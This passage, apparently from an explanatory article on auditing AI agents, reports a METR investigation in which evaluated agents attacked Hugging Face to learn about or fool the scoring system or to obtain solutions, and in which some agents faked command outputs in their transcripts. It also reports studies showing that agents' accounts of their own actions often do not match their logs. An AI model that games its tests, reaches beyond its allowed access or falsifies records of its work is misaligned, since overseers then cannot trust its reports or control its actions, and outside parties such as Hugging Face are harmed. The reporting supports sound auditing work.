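The agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer without breaking into anything. As far as METR knows, the right answer alone would have been enough to pass. But the agents believed that the scoring system would also check their transcripts for how they had found the flag, so they looked for ways to fool the system and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face.

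The agents' actions alone would also have fit another explanation, that they wanted to steal solutions. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these 100, 97 expressed an interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. For about 60 per cent, the main motive seemed to be understanding or reaching the scoring system, and for about 30 per cent, finding solutions or records. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully, and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

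Some of the agents' other actions support METR's interpretation. For example, they set up programs to report how the scoring system worked after they had submitted their answers. This could help other agents cheat, but not the agent that had already finished.

The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves, so they couldn't test its motives directly, for example by giving it the scoring system's code and checking whether it still attacked Hugging Face. The percentages therefore describe the reasons the agents wrote down, which may not be why they acted.

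The agents had also tampered with the evidence. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of commands or their results. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output in the transcript was "SPOOFTEST". Its reasoning showed that it had done this on purpose. METR noticed only small tests of the technique, but couldn't rule out better-hidden changes.

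The agents did not seem to try to falsify their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning, so the agents may not have learned to guard against a scoring system reading it. In this case, the written reasoning may have been more reliable than parts of the action log.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR found that the model often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

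OpenAI also limited the investigation. It agreed on seven questions with the investigators, could remove non-public information from their report, and allowed them to publish only 30 direct excerpts of reasoning. METR says the report discloses any redactions that were important to its conclusions, but readers can't check the report's account of the agents' motives against the full transcripts.

METR has called for broader investigations that also cover the causes of such behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged it and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

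### Comparing agents by their actions

Action logs are useful even when the reasoning is unavailable. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten AI agents that fix software bugs. A classifier given only patterns in an agent's actions identified the agent 85.7 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent by chance. For example, Claude 4 often read one file after another, while GPT-4o tended to edit the code after running a test.

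These patterns come from both the language model and the software around it, which determines which tools the agent can use and sometimes the order of its steps. Running the same model in two different sets of software changed its behavior about as much as switching between two generations of models from the same family. An auditor who notices a change in an agent's behavior should therefore check whether its developer changed the software around the model.

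Oderinwale also compared agents' accounts of their actions with logs of what they did. Claude 4's accounts mentioned 75 per cent of the actions it took. But only 50 per cent of the actions they mentioned matched the log, compared with 54 per cent when Oderinwale shuffled the accounts between runs. Shuffled accounts may match so well because most runs involve the same few kinds of action, such as reading, editing and testing. Even so, an account that matches the log no better than one from another run is poor evidence of what the agent did.

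Logs are better for checking whether an agent followed a specific rule, such as running a test before submitting its work. Oderinwale's search program answered such questions perfectly, while the best of six language models scored 0.28 out of 1. The comparison favours the program, because Oderinwale defined the right answers by the same kind of exact matching the program uses. But a simple search is a sensible way to check a simple rule, if the log is complete and nobody has tampered with it.

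An auditor can confirm from a log that an agent never opened a forbidden file, but not that it ignored a forbidden fact it already knew, such as the customers' tips in the delivery example.

### What developers have to share

For many models, outside auditors get only summaries of the reasoning, as the researchers did in the four-in-a-row tournament. If a summary doesn't mention a hint, the auditor can't tell whether the hint was also missing from the original reasoning. The auditor also can't delete a step from the original text and let the model continue. Even full reasoning may not be enough, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor.

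Some developers may give a few auditors much deeper access by embedding them in the company. Goyal and colleagues point out that these auditors would see more than a larger group of outsiders, but would be less independent. The two groups could complement each other, with embedded auditors examining the model's internals and full reasoning, and outsiders testing whether the public product behaves as the company claims.

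Laws in New York City, California and the European Union now require audits or related assessments of some AI systems, but a duty to assess or report doesn't necessarily give an auditor access to a model's reasoning. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues explain that the law defines these narrowly, in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face began during an evaluation and did not have to be reported under the law.
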